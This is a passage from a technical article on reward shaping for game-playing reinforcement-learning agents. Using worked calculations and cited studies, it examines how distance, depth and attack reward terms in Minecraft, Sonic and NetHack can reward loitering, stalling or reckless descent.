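This form doesn't penalize retreating, but it doesn't reward the agent twice for covering the same ground, so walking back and forth adds no reward. Fan and colleagues use it in MineDojo with a weight of 10 for milking cows, where the success reward is 200, and a weight of 1 for hunting cows. Yuan and colleagues use it to train Plan4MC's combat skills.

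In MineDojo's milking task, an agent that starts 10 blocks from a cow can get at most 100 points from the distance term, and it keeps them even if it never gets any milk. The term is therefore bounded but not neutral, though in practice it comes close, because an agent has to walk up to a cow to milk it. A successful agent gets almost the same distance reward as one that walks up to the cow and then does nothing, plus 200 points for the milk.

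The form also nearly meets the conditions of Lidayan, Dennis and Russell's proof, since the negative of the shortest distance so far is bounded and never decreases. But the proof uses the exact formula, including the $\gamma$ that the Minecraft terms omit.

Because animals move, an agent can get points for standing still while a cow wanders towards it. If the cow then runs away, the agent gets nothing for chasing it until the distance between them falls below its previous minimum, which is why Fan and colleagues reset that minimum after each hit. Yuan and colleagues describe no such reset. In their combat training the animal starts at most 2 blocks away, so once it is in view the distance term can add only about 2 points over the whole episode, before weighting, and can do little to teach the agent to chase.

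This reward also makes it harder for the network to predict what a step is worth, because the reward depends on the agent's record but the screen shows only the present scene. The same view of the same cow may be followed by a reward one time and by no reward another time.

### Paying the agent to stay close

For mining, Yuan and colleagues changed the formula:

$$f_t = \begin{cases} d_{t-1} - d_t & \text{if the block is in view, 1.5 blocks away or more} \\ 2 & \text{if it is closer than 1.5 blocks} \\ -2 & \text{if it is out of view} \end{cases}$$

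Their reason is that mining takes many steps in one place. A log needs about 60 consecutive hits under ordinary controls, and an agent that stops early has to start over. Under the difference form, the agent earns nothing until the log breaks. Under the best-so-far form, it also loses nothing by wandering off halfway. With 2 points per step, it earns 120 points while it hits, before discounting, so it can learn that standing by a tree is good long before it breaks its first log.

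A hypothetical walk shows how the forms of distance reward differ. The agent starts 6 blocks from a wood block, which stays in view, and moves one block per step. It walks to 3 blocks away, backs up to 5, walks to 1 and then stands still for five steps. All weights are 1, and the rewards are summed without discounting.

| Part of the walk | Level | Difference | Exact shaping, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Best-so-far | Mining term |
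|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, 6 to 3 | −12 | 3 | 3.12 | 3 | 3 |
| Retreat, 3 to 5 | −9 | −2 | −1.91 | 0 | −2 |
| Approach again, 5 to 1 | −10 | 4 | 4.10 | 2 | 5 |
| Stand still, 5 steps | −5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | −36 | 5 | 5.36 | 5 | 16 |

The difference form and the best-so-far form both give 5 points, because the agent ended at its closest point. If it had stopped after the retreat, the difference form would have given 1 point and the best-so-far form 3. Exact shaping gives 0.36 more than the difference form, and this extra amount is 1 percent of the level form's total with the sign reversed.

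If the agent stands still for 50 steps instead of five, the difference and best-so-far totals stay at 5, while the mining total rises from 16 to 106.

### Loitering beside the block

The mining term pays 2 points per step for standing near a block, whether or not the agent hits it. By the stalling condition, this income is worth up to

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} = \frac{2}{0.01} = 200$$

points at $\gamma = 0.99$. If breaking the block ends the episode, a success reward below 200 makes it better to loiter than to mine. The 60 steps of hitting don't change the comparison, since the agent collects its 2 points per step during them either way.

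Plan4MC's agents have up to 500 steps to harvest a log and up to 1,000 to harvest cobblestone. Standing beside the block for the whole of that time would earn:

| Longest episode | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ | No discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, 500 steps | 199 | 787 | 1,000 |
| Cobblestone, 1,000 steps | 200 | 1,265 | 2,000 |

Each figure is also the success reward at which mining immediately becomes as good as never mining. A designer who raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999, perhaps to help the agent plan further ahead, would need a success reward four to six times as large.

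Yuan and colleagues don't report enough to tell whether Plan4MC's agents faced this incentive. They trained each skill on a weighted sum of the shaping terms and the success reward, but they don't give the weights or the discount factor, or say whether success ends a training episode. MineRL's *General Information* describes an older Minecraft task in which the episode ends when the agent reaches a block 64 metres away and receives 100 points. If a mining episode instead continues after success, the agent gives up very little by breaking the block, since it can stand beside the next one.

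The calculation shows an incentive to loiter, but Yuan and colleagues report no agent that did. The policies they kept harvested logs in 56 percent of training episodes and cobblestone in 47 percent, so the distance term did not stop them from learning to mine. Those figures don't rule out loitering at other times, because Yuan and colleagues kept the version of each policy with the highest success rate, and a version that spent its episodes standing by a tree would not have been selected.

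### When the target drops out of view

The simulated lidar that supplies these distances measures only along rays the designer chooses, so it can miss its target. *Privileged Observation*, a page of MineDojo's documentation, describes a shaping term for approaching a sheep. In this example, the lidar casts 36 rays from the front of the agent at 10-degree intervals, and the term uses the shortest distance at which any ray hits a sheep.

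At 10 blocks, neighbouring rays are about 1.7 blocks apart. A sheep is about one block wide, so it can stand between two rays and go undetected. The agent can also lose sight of the sheep by turning its head. The measured distance may therefore switch between a number and no reading even though neither has changed position.

Yuan and colleagues treat the distance to an unseen target as infinite, and in mining they subtract 2 points for every step in which the agent doesn't see the target. This penalty gives the agent a reason to find the block and keep looking at it. Without the penalty, an agent could also earn extra points by approaching a block while looking at it, turning round, walking away with the block out of view and then approaching it again. With the penalty, this gains points only if the agent can retreat by more than 2 blocks per step.

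The formula is harder to apply on the step when the target comes back into view. The reward is then the previous distance minus the new one, but the previous distance was infinite, so a program has to replace that infinity with something. If a programmer used the lidar's maximum range, which is 999 in the documentation's example, catching sight of a block 5 blocks away would earn 994 points. The agent could then look away for 2 points and look back for another 994. Giving no reward on the step when the target reappears would avoid the problem. Yuan and colleagues don't say what they did, but their agents would hardly have learned to mine if glancing at a block had earned that much.

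### Straight lines and walking routes

Fan and colleagues call their lidar distance "geodesic", which usually means the length of the shortest route along a surface, but a lidar ray measures a straight line. The ray stops at the first thing it hits, so the agent gets no distance signal for a cow behind a stone wall. A ravine or a river is worse, because a cow on the far side is in plain view, perhaps 10 blocks away, while the walk round to it may be 60 blocks long. Plan4MC's walking policy has a similar weakness, since it uses map coordinates and ignores height and obstacles.

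Suppose the agent can get within 6 blocks of the cow by walking to the river bank, but the only bridge is 25 blocks from the cow. Without discounting, an agent that crosses the bridge regains every point it lost on the detour, so crossing is still the best policy. But an agent that has only walked to the bank loses points with each step towards the bridge. The bank is a local optimum, better than everything nearby but not the best place overall.

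Walking distance would be a better guide, but it is hard to compute in Minecraft. An agent can dig through a hill or lay blocks across a river, so the shortest route depends on its tools and materials. Yuan and colleagues limit the problem by keeping distances short, which leaves fewer places for a ravine to block the way. They train their walking policy on goals 10 blocks away. When Plan4MC carries out a task, the exploration skill searches until the lidar detects the target, then brings the agent within 3 blocks of it before the mining or combat skill takes over.

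Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call it deception when a measure of progress leads a search away from its objective. They studied it in mazes whose dead ends come close to the goal, using evolutionary search to breed neural networks that steered a simulated robot. In one version of the experiment, the robots that got closest to the goal became the parents of the next generation. In the other, called novelty search, the parents were the robots that behaved least like earlier ones, regardless of how close they got to the goal.

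Novelty search found the goal in far fewer trials than the search guided by distance. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in nearly every attempt, while the search guided by distance almost always failed. Ignoring the goal can evidently work better than following a bad measure of it. This probably depends on the maze, though. An enclosed maze has a limited number of places to end up, so a robot that keeps trying new ones will reach the goal before long. Minecraft's plains have far more new places, most of them useless. This is a good reason to combine the two approaches as Plan4MC does, rewarding the agent for covering new ground until the target is in view and for getting closer after that.

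### Getting out of the dead end

Trott and colleagues tested whether a distance reward could guide an agent without causing it to get stuck. They trained with PPO and ran each of their first three experiments five times.

Their simplest test was a flat maze in which the agent knew only its own coordinates and those of the goal, and had 50 steps. With the distance reward, the agent learned in every run to follow a corridor at the top of the maze that brought it closer to the goal but did not lead there, so it never reached the goal. The next test put a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze with a limit of 500 steps. The distance reward again failed in all five runs, because the agent pressed against the wall between itself and the goal.

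Methods that used only the success reward did slightly better. Hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the place the agent reached as the goal, found the real goal in one of five runs in the flat maze and three of five in the U-shaped maze, but never reached it reliably. Agents trained with a curiosity reward found the goal in two of five runs in the U-shaped maze.

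The distance reward also failed in the remaining experiments, which had no walls. In one, an agent moved around a 13 by 13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and had to switch some of them on to copy a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels. Switching on the right pixels steadily reduces this distance to zero, so the agent never had to increase it to reach the goal. But early in training the agent acted at random. If the picture has 10 lit pixels, a random switch is right 10 times in 169 and wrong 159 times, so it adds about 0.9 to the distance on average. The agent soon learned to leave the pixels alone and made no further progress.

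In Minecraft, Trott and colleagues gave an agent 100 steps to copy a small structure, drawn from 4,806 possible ones, by placing and removing blocks. They measured distance as the number of blocks that differed from the target. Within about 1,000 episodes, the agent had learned never to place a block. A distance reward can therefore mislead an agent even when the direct route is open, if an untrained agent's attempts usually increase the distance.

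Trott and colleagues call their remedy Sibling Rivalry. They run two episodes from the same start towards the same goal $g$, and treat the place where one episode ended as an "anti-goal" $\bar g$ for the other. An episode that reaches the goal earns 1. One that ends somewhere else, in state $s$, earns

$$\min\big(0,\; -d(s,g) + d(s,\bar g)\big).$$

Each run now loses a point for every block between its endpoint and the goal, and gains a point for every block between its endpoint and that of its sibling run. Say one run ends in a dead end 5 blocks from the goal. If the other also ends 5 blocks from the goal, and 1 block from the first, it earns −5 + 1 = −4. If it instead ends 12 blocks from the goal and 9 blocks from the first, it earns −12 + 9 = −3. Leaving the dead end therefore earns more, although it takes the agent further from the goal.

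The training step also leaves out the run that ended closer to the goal, unless it succeeded or the two runs ended near each other. Otherwise PPO would keep reinforcing the trip into the dead end. Once the agent starts to succeed, the extra reward fades without any adjustment. When one sibling ends at the goal, the anti-goal and the goal are almost the same place, so the two distances cancel and a failed run gets about zero, leaving only the success reward.

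With this change, the agent reached the goal in all five runs of both mazes. It also learned to copy the pictures in the pixel task and to build with high accuracy in Minecraft. Its advantage is clearest in the mazes, because hindsight experience replay also learned the pixel task quickly, and Trott and colleagues did not compare the Minecraft agent with other methods in detail.

The method needs complete episodes and control over where they begin, which is possible in a simulator but mostly not with a robot in a kitchen. It also has a setting $\epsilon$ that determines how close together two runs must end for the better one to count in training. In the longest U-shaped mazes, almost every point along the route is further from the goal in a straight line than the dead end is. Trott and colleagues found that success in these mazes depended heavily on choosing $\epsilon$ carefully, and that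 the range of values that worked shrank as the distance became more misleading.

### Sonic and the cost of going back

OpenAI researchers encountered a milder version of the same problem in Sonic the Hedgehog, a video game series in which the player runs through each level from left to right. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, built a benchmark from 58 levels. Agents gained points for moving right and lost them for moving left, in proportion to the distance covered. An agent that reached the end of a level earned 9,000 points in total, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed. This reward is the difference form with the end of the level as the target.

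Some levels require the player to run left. In one part of the Labyrinth Zone, the path leads right, turns back left, and then goes right again past the point where it first turned. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to go back and make up the lost ground. During that time, the agent's total reward is lower than if it had stood still at the turning point.

Discounting makes the detour look worse still. Take an agent that always runs at the same speed and has to go left for $a$ steps, after which the way to the right is open for ever. Each step earns or costs $v$ points. Going back costs $v(1-\gamma^a)/(1-\gamma)$, and running right afterwards is worth $\gamma^a v/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment of decision. The detour is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the cost, which simplifies to

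$$\gamma^a > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Nichol and colleagues used for PPO, the condition holds for up to 68 steps. A step in the benchmark lasts a fifteenth of a second, so 68 steps is about four and a half seconds of leftward running. If half of the average player's detour in the Labyrinth Zone goes left, that half takes 150 to 225 steps. An agent that maximised this reward perfectly would therefore stay at the turning point, even if it knew the way.

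This result comes from the missing $\gamma$ in the plain difference. With exact shaping, standing still and taking the detour would collect the same discounted total, so a success reward at the end of the level would make the detour the better choice. The penalty of $(1-\gamma)$ times the distance looked tiny in the table above, but over a long detour it can add up enough to change which choice is best. It has much less time to add up in Plan4MC's walking policy, because episodes there last only 50 steps.

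Nichol and colleagues instead trained their agents on the best-so-far form. An agent then earns points for getting further right than before in the episode and loses none for running back. The detour now has a positive value because it leads to new ground. They report a "sizable performance boost" from the change but give no figure.

Nichol and colleagues point out that removing the penalty doesn't tell the agent where to go. For 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 steps, the agent receives no reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at the end of that gap is discounted to between 5 and 1 percent of its value. The distance reward is sparse again over this stretch of the level, so the agent has to find the way by exploring.

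In 2018, the algorithms scored far below human players. Each algorithm had a million steps on each of 11 test levels, or about 18 hours of play per level. PPO averaged 1,489 points. A script that ignored the screen and replayed its most successful sequences of button presses averaged 1,904, and Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, averaged 2,749. PPO averaged 3,128 after first training on the other 47 levels. Four human players, with two hours of practice on those 47 levels and one hour on each test level, averaged 7,438. Sonic also requires well-timed jumps and the use of levers, doors and swings, so the need to run back can explain only part of this gap.

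## Depth terms: paying an agent to dig down and come back

Iron and diamonds lie underground in Minecraft, where a distance term is of little use because the lidar can't reach an ore 40 blocks below the grass. The agent's height is always available from the simulator, though, and digging down usually brings the agent closer to ore. For Plan4MC's mining skill, Yuan and colleagues rewarded the agent for digging deeper and then for climbing back up.

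### New lows and new highs

Let $y_t$ be the agent's height after step $t$. One policy learns to dig down and earns

$$f^{\text{down}}_t = \max\left(\min_{t'<t} y_{t'} - y_t,\; 0\right), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} f^{\text{down}}_t = y_0 - \min_t y_t.$$

Another policy learns to climb back and earns

$$f^{\text{up}}_t = \max\left(y_t - \max_{t'<t} y_{t'},\; 0\right), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} f^{\text{up}}_t = \max_t y_t - y_0.$$

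Both formulas apply the best-so-far form to height. The digging policy gets a point for each block it descends below its previous lowest position, and the climbing policy gets a point for each block it rises above its previous highest position. Over an episode, the points add up to the total depth or height gained, so an agent earns nothing extra by moving up and down over the same blocks.

Suppose an agent starts at height 64, digs to 60, climbs to 62, digs to 55 and returns to 64. Without discounting or weights, it earns:

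| Part of the trip | Dig-down term | Difference form, paying for descent | Climbing term, record kept from the start | Climbing term, record restarted at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 60 | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
| 60 to 62 | 0 | −2 | 0 | – |
| 62 to 55 | 5 | 7 | 0 | – |
| 55 to 64 | 0 | −9 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

### Why one policy digs and another climbs

Plan4MC's exploration skill works only on the surface, so the agent has to come back up before it can look for trees or cows.

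A single difference-form term would give no net reward for this round trip. The agent would gain 9 points on the way down and lose them on the way up, so a successful trip would score no more than staying on the grass, while staying at the bottom would score 9.

The climbing term solves this only if its height record restarts at the bottom. If the record covered the whole trip, the agent's starting height would already be its highest, and climbing back to the surface would never beat it. The record restarts automatically if the climbing policy trains in its own episodes.

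With separate policies, the network also doesn't have to determine which way to go. Halfway down a shaft, the right direction depends on whether the agent already has what it came for, and the view may look similar in both cases. The mining skill has 4.0 million parameters, while each of Plan4MC's other skills for handling blocks and animals has 2.0 million, which is consistent with the mining skill containing two networks of the usual size.

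A single potential could reward both the descent and the return if it rose with depth until the agent had ore and with height afterwards. The 1999 experiments with numbered flags used a similar potential, which depended on what the agent had already collected. The ore-based potential would also make the reward depend on having ore, which Yuan and colleagues' depth terms do not.

### What the depth terms leave out

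Under the depth term alone, the best policy mines only the ore directly in its way. A shaft 30 blocks deep earns 30 points whether or not it passes through iron. If the agent stops to mine iron in the wall, it gets no reward for the iron and has less time left to dig. Yuan and colleagues trained the mining skill in episodes of at most 50 steps, so a ten-step detour would use up at least a fifth of an episode.

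Depth is still a reasonable proxy, since an agent that stays on the surface will find very little iron. Plan4MC has no separate skill for finding iron ore, so its agent has to find ore by digging. It gets iron in some test episodes, as the section on measured results shows. But depth can't be used to tell which of two equally deep shafts is better.

The climbing term has a similar gap, because it rewards height but doesn't account for where the surface is. An agent can climb out of a shaft by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot, and if it continues above ground, it builds a tower and keeps earning reward. The 50-step limit keeps the tower short in training, but Plan4MC runs the mining skill for up to 1,000 steps when using it in a task. Switching to another skill at ground level would prevent this.

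Neither formula penalizes lost health, so lava matters only if it kills the agent and ends the episode. Even then, the agent loses only the points it could still have earned, which are few near the end of an episode. An agent that falls 20 blocks into a cave gets 20 points at once and keeps them even if the fall kills it.

Experienced players avoid digging straight down for this reason, and cut a staircase instead. Suppose that digging straight down gains half a block per step with a 1 percent risk of death each step, while a staircase gains a quarter of a block per step with no risk. Over 50 steps, the straight shaft earns nearly 20 points on average and the staircase earns 12.5. Training would favour the straight shaft, even though about 40 percent of the agents that dig it die.

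Much of the danger of digging straight down doesn't show up within the 50-step limit. Digging straight down 50 blocks takes 100 steps, and the agent survives only 37 percent of attempts. With the staircase, the same descent takes 200 steps and the agent always survives. Lava is also most common near the bottom of the world, which an agent that starts each short episode at the surface may seldom reach in training.

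These numbers are invented to show the incentive. Yuan and colleagues don't describe any agent that died from digging or report how often the mining agents died.

### Choosing a model by its return

Yuan and colleagues trained the mining skill for 400,000 steps in a forest, with blocks breaking ten times faster than normal. That is at least 8,000 episodes, or about ten hours on one graphics card at the speed they report. They kept the faster digging when they tested the agent on tasks that need ore, so it did not have to adjust to slower digging.

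A policy's performance rises and falls during training, so researchers usually save several versions and keep one. For most of Plan4MC's skills, Yuan and colleagues kept the version with the highest success rate. The mining skill had no success rate in training, so they kept the version with the highest return. They did the same for the exploration skill, whose return measures how much ground the agent covers.

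Selecting by success rate rejects an agent that loiters beside a tree, however high its return. Selecting by return removes that check and picks a version that digs two blocks deeper than another, even if it dies more often or misses more ore.

Counting the ore each version brought up, or how many of its agents returned alive, would have tested the versions independently of the reward. The later ore tasks are also independent of the reward, but they test the whole agent, including its planner and other skills, after the digging policy has been chosen.

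### Dungeon depth in NetHack

NetHack, a text-based game first released in 1987, involves a similar trip on a much larger scale. The hero must descend through more than 50 dungeon levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor and get back out. Reaching a new level is progress, but deeper levels have stronger monsters, and death ends the game permanently.

There is little evidence that rewarding descent makes agents reckless. Researchers have mostly trained NetHack agents on the game's score or on exploration, both of which encourage descent without rewarding depth alone.

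Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, turned the game into a testbed and trained agents on several rewards. In the score task, the reward is the increase in the game's score, which early on comes mostly from killing monsters and reaching new levels. In the scout task, the agent gets a point for each newly revealed square of the map, so it also has a reason to go down once it has seen a level. After a billion steps of training, the averages were:

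| Character | Score task: dungeon level | Score task: experience level | Score task: time steps | Scout task: dungeon level | Scout task: experience level | Scout task: time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 5.4 | 3.2 | 932 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 838 |
| Valkyrie | 4.8 | 2.8 | 908 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 852 |
| Wizard | 3.5 | 1.6 | 615 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 735 |
| Tourist | 1.1 | 1.0 | 795 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 580 |

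Characters gain experience levels by killing monsters, and higher levels make them stronger. The monk and Valkyrie trained to scout got about as deep as those trained on score, but they were roughly one experience level lower and their games were 6 to 10 percent shorter. This looks like mild recklessness in those two characters, but the wizard trained to scout went deeper and lasted longer than the one trained on score.

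Küttler and colleagues take the more favourable view that a weak character deep in the dungeon may be following a sensible plan, at least for the first few levels. NetHack creates harder monsters for more experienced characters, so an agent that avoids fights keeps its opponents weaker and is less likely to die early. Human players sometimes delay gaining experience on purpose.

In the highest-scoring games, that plan tends to end with an inexperienced character killed deep in the dungeon. A gnome lord killed one Valkyrie on dungeon level 12 at experience level 5, and a vampire killed another on dungeon level 10 at experience level 4. As training went on and agents went deeper, starvation and traps caused fewer of the deaths and stronger monsters caused more. That shift would happen with any agent that learned to survive the first levels, so it doesn't show that these agents descended too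 fast.

### Staying at the top for the score

Rewarding score can also produce the opposite behaviour. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that ranked programs by how often they won the game and then by median score. No program came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. It rewarded teams for getting a modest score with weak characters, and some kept their agents on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. Two of the leading neural entries seem to have stayed on the first level. Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food.

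The winning program, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until it reached experience level 8 and then went down rapidly, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). Its median score was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. People wrote AutoAscend's rules by hand, so its success is evidence of what good NetHack play looks like, but it reveals little about what an agent would learn from a depth reward.

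An agent can raise its score without limit by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear, as Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues point out in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026). The scout reward, by contrast, is bounded because the map is finite, and an agent has to go down to collect all of it. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that expert players can win the game while deliberately keeping their score fairly low.

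The clearest case of a dive that went wrong is in *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), where Claude Opus 5.5 played NetHack and wrote notes and tools for its later games, while the model itself stayed unchanged. In one early game, it dug down to dungeon level 11 at experience level 1. With 3 of its 18 hit points left, it prayed for help, bypassing a safety check it had written, and died with a score of 576.

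In a later game the model scored 25,822 while following a rule to dig down if it had a digging tool, and otherwise to kill monsters and gain experience first. Its average score over ten games reached 9,015 at that stage, mostly because of three games in which it had gained experience first. Singh and colleagues show the dive in the earlier game, but they also attribute the early death to the failed prayer. Nobody had trained the model on a depth reward, so the game with the early death shows how dangerous a fast descent can be, but not that a reward caused the descent.

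### Rewarding the way back up

Matthews and colleagues provide a closer parallel to Plan4MC's climbing term. They trained PPO on the scout reward for 40 billion steps and looked at which parts of the dungeon it reached. A side branch called the Gnomish Mines begins somewhere on levels 2 to 4, but PPO entered it in fewer than half of its games. It had probably learned to keep going down and never go back up, even when it had missed the entrance.

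Adding a reward for moving up a level led PPO to enter the mines far more often. Matthews and colleagues define this reward as the negative of the change in level number, which would also penalize the agent for each level it descends. Before discounting, an agent could not then gain anything by running up and down the same stairs. The scout reward still gave it a reason to go deeper.

Even with this term, PPO rarely reached the Oracle, a character who lives on levels 5 to 9 of the main dungeon. Matthews and colleagues did better with two linked policies. One repeatedly chooses how to weight five rewards, including those for exploring and for going up, and the other acts on that choice. This agent regularly reached the mines and the Oracle. It also found Sokoban, a branch entered by an upward staircase, about twice as often as the next best agent.

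Plan4MC uses a simpler version of the same idea, with one policy for going down and another for coming back. In NetHack, the agent also has to learn when to switch, because a trip to the bottom may require several returns to earlier levels.

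## Attack terms: paying an agent for each hit

An agent that has walked up to a cow has collected almost all the available distance reward but still has no beef. It has to hit the cow with a sword, usually more than once, and the cow runs away after the first blow. An attack term rewards the agent for each hit. The number of hits is limited because a cow dies after a few, whereas the soccer robot could touch its ball any number of times without destroying it.

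### A small payment and a large one

For hunting cows, Fan and colleagues add three rewards together:

$$r_t = 5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{valid attack}] + \max\left(d^{\min}_{t-1} - d^{\min}_t,\; 0\right) + 200\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{cow killed}]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ equals 1 on steps when the event in brackets happens and 0 otherwise, and $d^{\min}_t$ is the agent's smallest distance from the cow so far. A kill earns as much reward as 40 hits. The agent starts with a diamond sword, one of the strongest weapons in the game. For monsters such as spiders and zombies, Fan and colleagues keep the rewards of 5 per hit and 200 per kill but leave out the distance term. They don't explain why, but hostile monsters usually come to the player anyway.

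Yuan and colleagues pay according to aim:

$$f^{\text{attack}}_t = \begin{cases} 90 & \text{for a valid attack with the target at the centre of view} \\ 1 & \text{for a valid attack with the target off centre} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Plan4MC added this term and the distance term to a reward from a model that scores how well the video matches a description of the task. That reward alone was not enough to teach the agent to chase and strike animals. The gap between 90 and 1 gives the agent a strong reason to look straight at its target. We can't compare the 90 directly with MineDojo's 5 without knowing how Plan4MC weighted its reward terms.

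### How a program recognises a hit

Yuan and colleagues recognise a valid attack by the wear on the agent's tool, and use lidar to check where the target is. According to the Minecraft Wiki, a sword loses one point of durability each time it damages a creature, so wear is good evidence that a blow has landed, but not of which creature it hit. If an agent is supposed to hunt a cow but hits a sheep, its sword still wears down. The lidar then detects a sheep at the centre of the view, so by the formula the agent gets 1 point instead of 90.

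A sword also loses two points of durability when it breaks any block that takes time to break by hand. A program that checks only whether durability has fallen would count the broken block as a hit, while one that checks for a loss of exactly one point would not. The error usually adds 1 point of reward, because the agent is looking at the block. But if the agent breaks some leaves with a cow behind them, the cow is then at the centre of the view. If the program reads the lidar at that moment, the agent gets 90 points without having touched the cow.

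A sword can also hurt creatures right beside its target. If the sword has nearly recovered from its last swing and the player is standing or walking, a blow takes 1 health point from each of them, so hitting a sheep can injure the cow next to it.

Fan and colleagues don't define a valid attack in their task descriptions. The definition matters because they put cows, sheep and pigs near the agent as distractors. If a hit on any animal counted, an agent early in training could earn 5 points by hitting the nearest one. An agent that had already learned to kill the cow would have little reason to make a detour for those points. Walking 3 blocks to another animal takes about 15 steps, and delaying a 200-point kill by 15 steps lowers its discounted value by 28 points at $\gamma = 0.99$.

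Kills are easier to recognise than hits. The MineDojo code for combat tasks uses the game's own count of how many creatures of the named type the player has killed, so killing a sheep doesn't count as killing a cow. But if a designer saves time by restarting an episode without generating a new world, the game keeps its old kill count. The documentation tells designers to subtract the kills made in earlier episodes. Otherwise, an agent that had killed one cow would succeed on the first step of every later episode.

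### How many hits a cow can take

Combat rules depend on the version of Minecraft. MineDojo builds on version 0.4.4 of the MineRL simulator, according to MineRL's *Other Minecraft Interfaces*, and MineRL lists that version as running Minecraft 1.11.2. In Minecraft's main edition, swords have needed time to recover between swings since version 1.9, so this rule applies in MineDojo.

A cow has 10 health points and a diamond sword takes off 7, so two full-strength blows kill it. Two rules limit how quickly they can follow each other. After a blow, the cow turns red for half a second, as the Minecraft Wiki describes, and any further blow that is no stronger does no damage and causes no wear. The sword also loses strength if the player swings it too soon. For a sword, the fraction of full damage is

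$$0.2 + 0.8\left(\frac{k + 0.5}{12.5}\right)^2,$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $k$ is the number of game updates since the last swing. Minecraft updates 20 times per second. If the agent acts once per update, the cow's half-second of immunity lasts 10 steps. A second blow after 10 steps has 76 percent of full strength and does 5.4 points of damage, which is enough to finish off a cow with 3 points left.

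An agent that swings at every step never lets the sword recover. Each blow has about 21 percent of full strength, and only one in ten gets past the immunity. Those that do get past it deal about 1.5 points of damage each, so the cow dies on the seventh.

| How the agent attacks the cow | Damage per hit | Hits to kill | Total at 5 per hit | Total at 90 per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond sword, waiting for full strength | 7 | 2 | 10 | 180 |
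| Wooden sword, waiting for full strength | 4 | 3 | 15 | 270 |
| Diamond sword, swinging at every step | 1.5 | 7 | 35 | 630 |

The totals leave out discounting and the reward for the kill. They rise as the weapon or technique gets worse, because the term counts hits and a weak attacker needs more of them. A diamond sword keeps the total low only if the agent also learns to wait between swings. A bare fist would need ten hits even at full strength, but a program that detects hits by tool wear would not count any of them.

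### When extra hits are worth the delay

By the stalling condition, an agent that delays a 200-point kill loses about 2 points per step at $\gamma = 0.99$. At 5 points per hit, it has to land a hit at least every 2.5 steps to make up for that. A single cow can take damage only once every 10 steps, so hitting it earns at most 0.5 points per step, which is too little to justify delaying the kill forever, even if the cow could survive every hit.

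Because the points arrive in lumps, a slightly different formula is more accurate for longer gaps between hits. Suppose each hit earns $a$ points, and the agent can hit again $n$ steps later. If it kills the cow now, it gets $a + S$. If it lands a harmless hit first and kills the cow with the next one, it gets $a + \gamma^n(a + S)$. The harmless hit is worthwhile when

$$S < \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma^n}\,a.$$

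The table gives the success reward at which the two choices are equally good when $\gamma$ is 0.99. Above that reward, the agent should kill the cow as soon as it can.

| Steps between hits | 5 points per hit | 90 points per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 851 |
| 13 | 36 | 645 |
| 20 | 22 | 404 |
| 40 | 10 | 182 |

MineDojo's success reward of 200 points is more than four times what is needed to make extra hits not worthwhile, even if the agent lands them at the fastest possible rate. If each hit earned 90 points and the success reward stayed the same, an extra hit would be worthwhile whenever the agent could land one within 36 steps, or 1.8 seconds. The designer would need a success reward of more than 851 to prevent this.

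The cow still dies after seven weak hits at most, so the agent can't stall for long. From the first hit onwards, with a success reward of 200 and a hit every 10 steps, the discounted totals are:

| | Two strong hits | Seven weak hits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points per hit | 190 | 136 |
| 90 points per hit | 352 | 585 |

At 5 points per hit, the agent gains by learning to time its blows, but at 90 it does better to keep swinging wildly, which an untrained agent is likely to do anyway. A higher discount factor also favors weak hits. At $\gamma = 0.999$, they would be worthwhile even at 5 points each unless the success reward exceeded 497.

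These results depend on rewarding damage rather than swings. If a program counted every swing at the cow as a valid attack, an agent that swung constantly would get 5 points per step, well over the threshold of 2. With a success reward of 200, its discounted total would be about 339, compared with 190 for the two strong hits. Yuan and colleagues' detector avoids this because blows during the immunity period cause no wear in Minecraft.

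A herd could also raise the rate of hits, since each animal has its own half-second of immunity. With five cows within reach, an agent could turn to a new one after each blow and land a hit every two steps. That is just fast enough to make stalling worthwhile under MineDojo's weights, but each extra hit gains the agent less than 1 point. A designer can set MineDojo's combat tasks to add new creatures during the episode, and every new cow would allow up to six more non-lethal hits.

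Real agents are unlikely to reach these rates. A blow knocks the cow back and makes it run, so the next hit usually comes much more than 10 steps later. Monsters fight back, and an agent that prolongs the fight risks dying before it gets the 200 points. The game doesn't show a cow's health, so the agent can only guess which blow will kill it.

Plan4MC's combat policies killed their animals in 21 and 30 percent of training episodes. Poor aim is a likelier cause of these low success rates than stalling. In the example task in the project's code, PKU-RL's *Plan4MC*, an agent hunts a sheep with a diamond sword. An agent that kept landing even the weakest hits with that sword would kill a cow in about 60 steps. Combat episodes last up to 400 steps, so an agent that fails for a whole episode is probably not hitting the animal very often. Selecting policies by success rate would also have removed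 versions that wounded animals without killing them.

### Restarting the distance record after a hit

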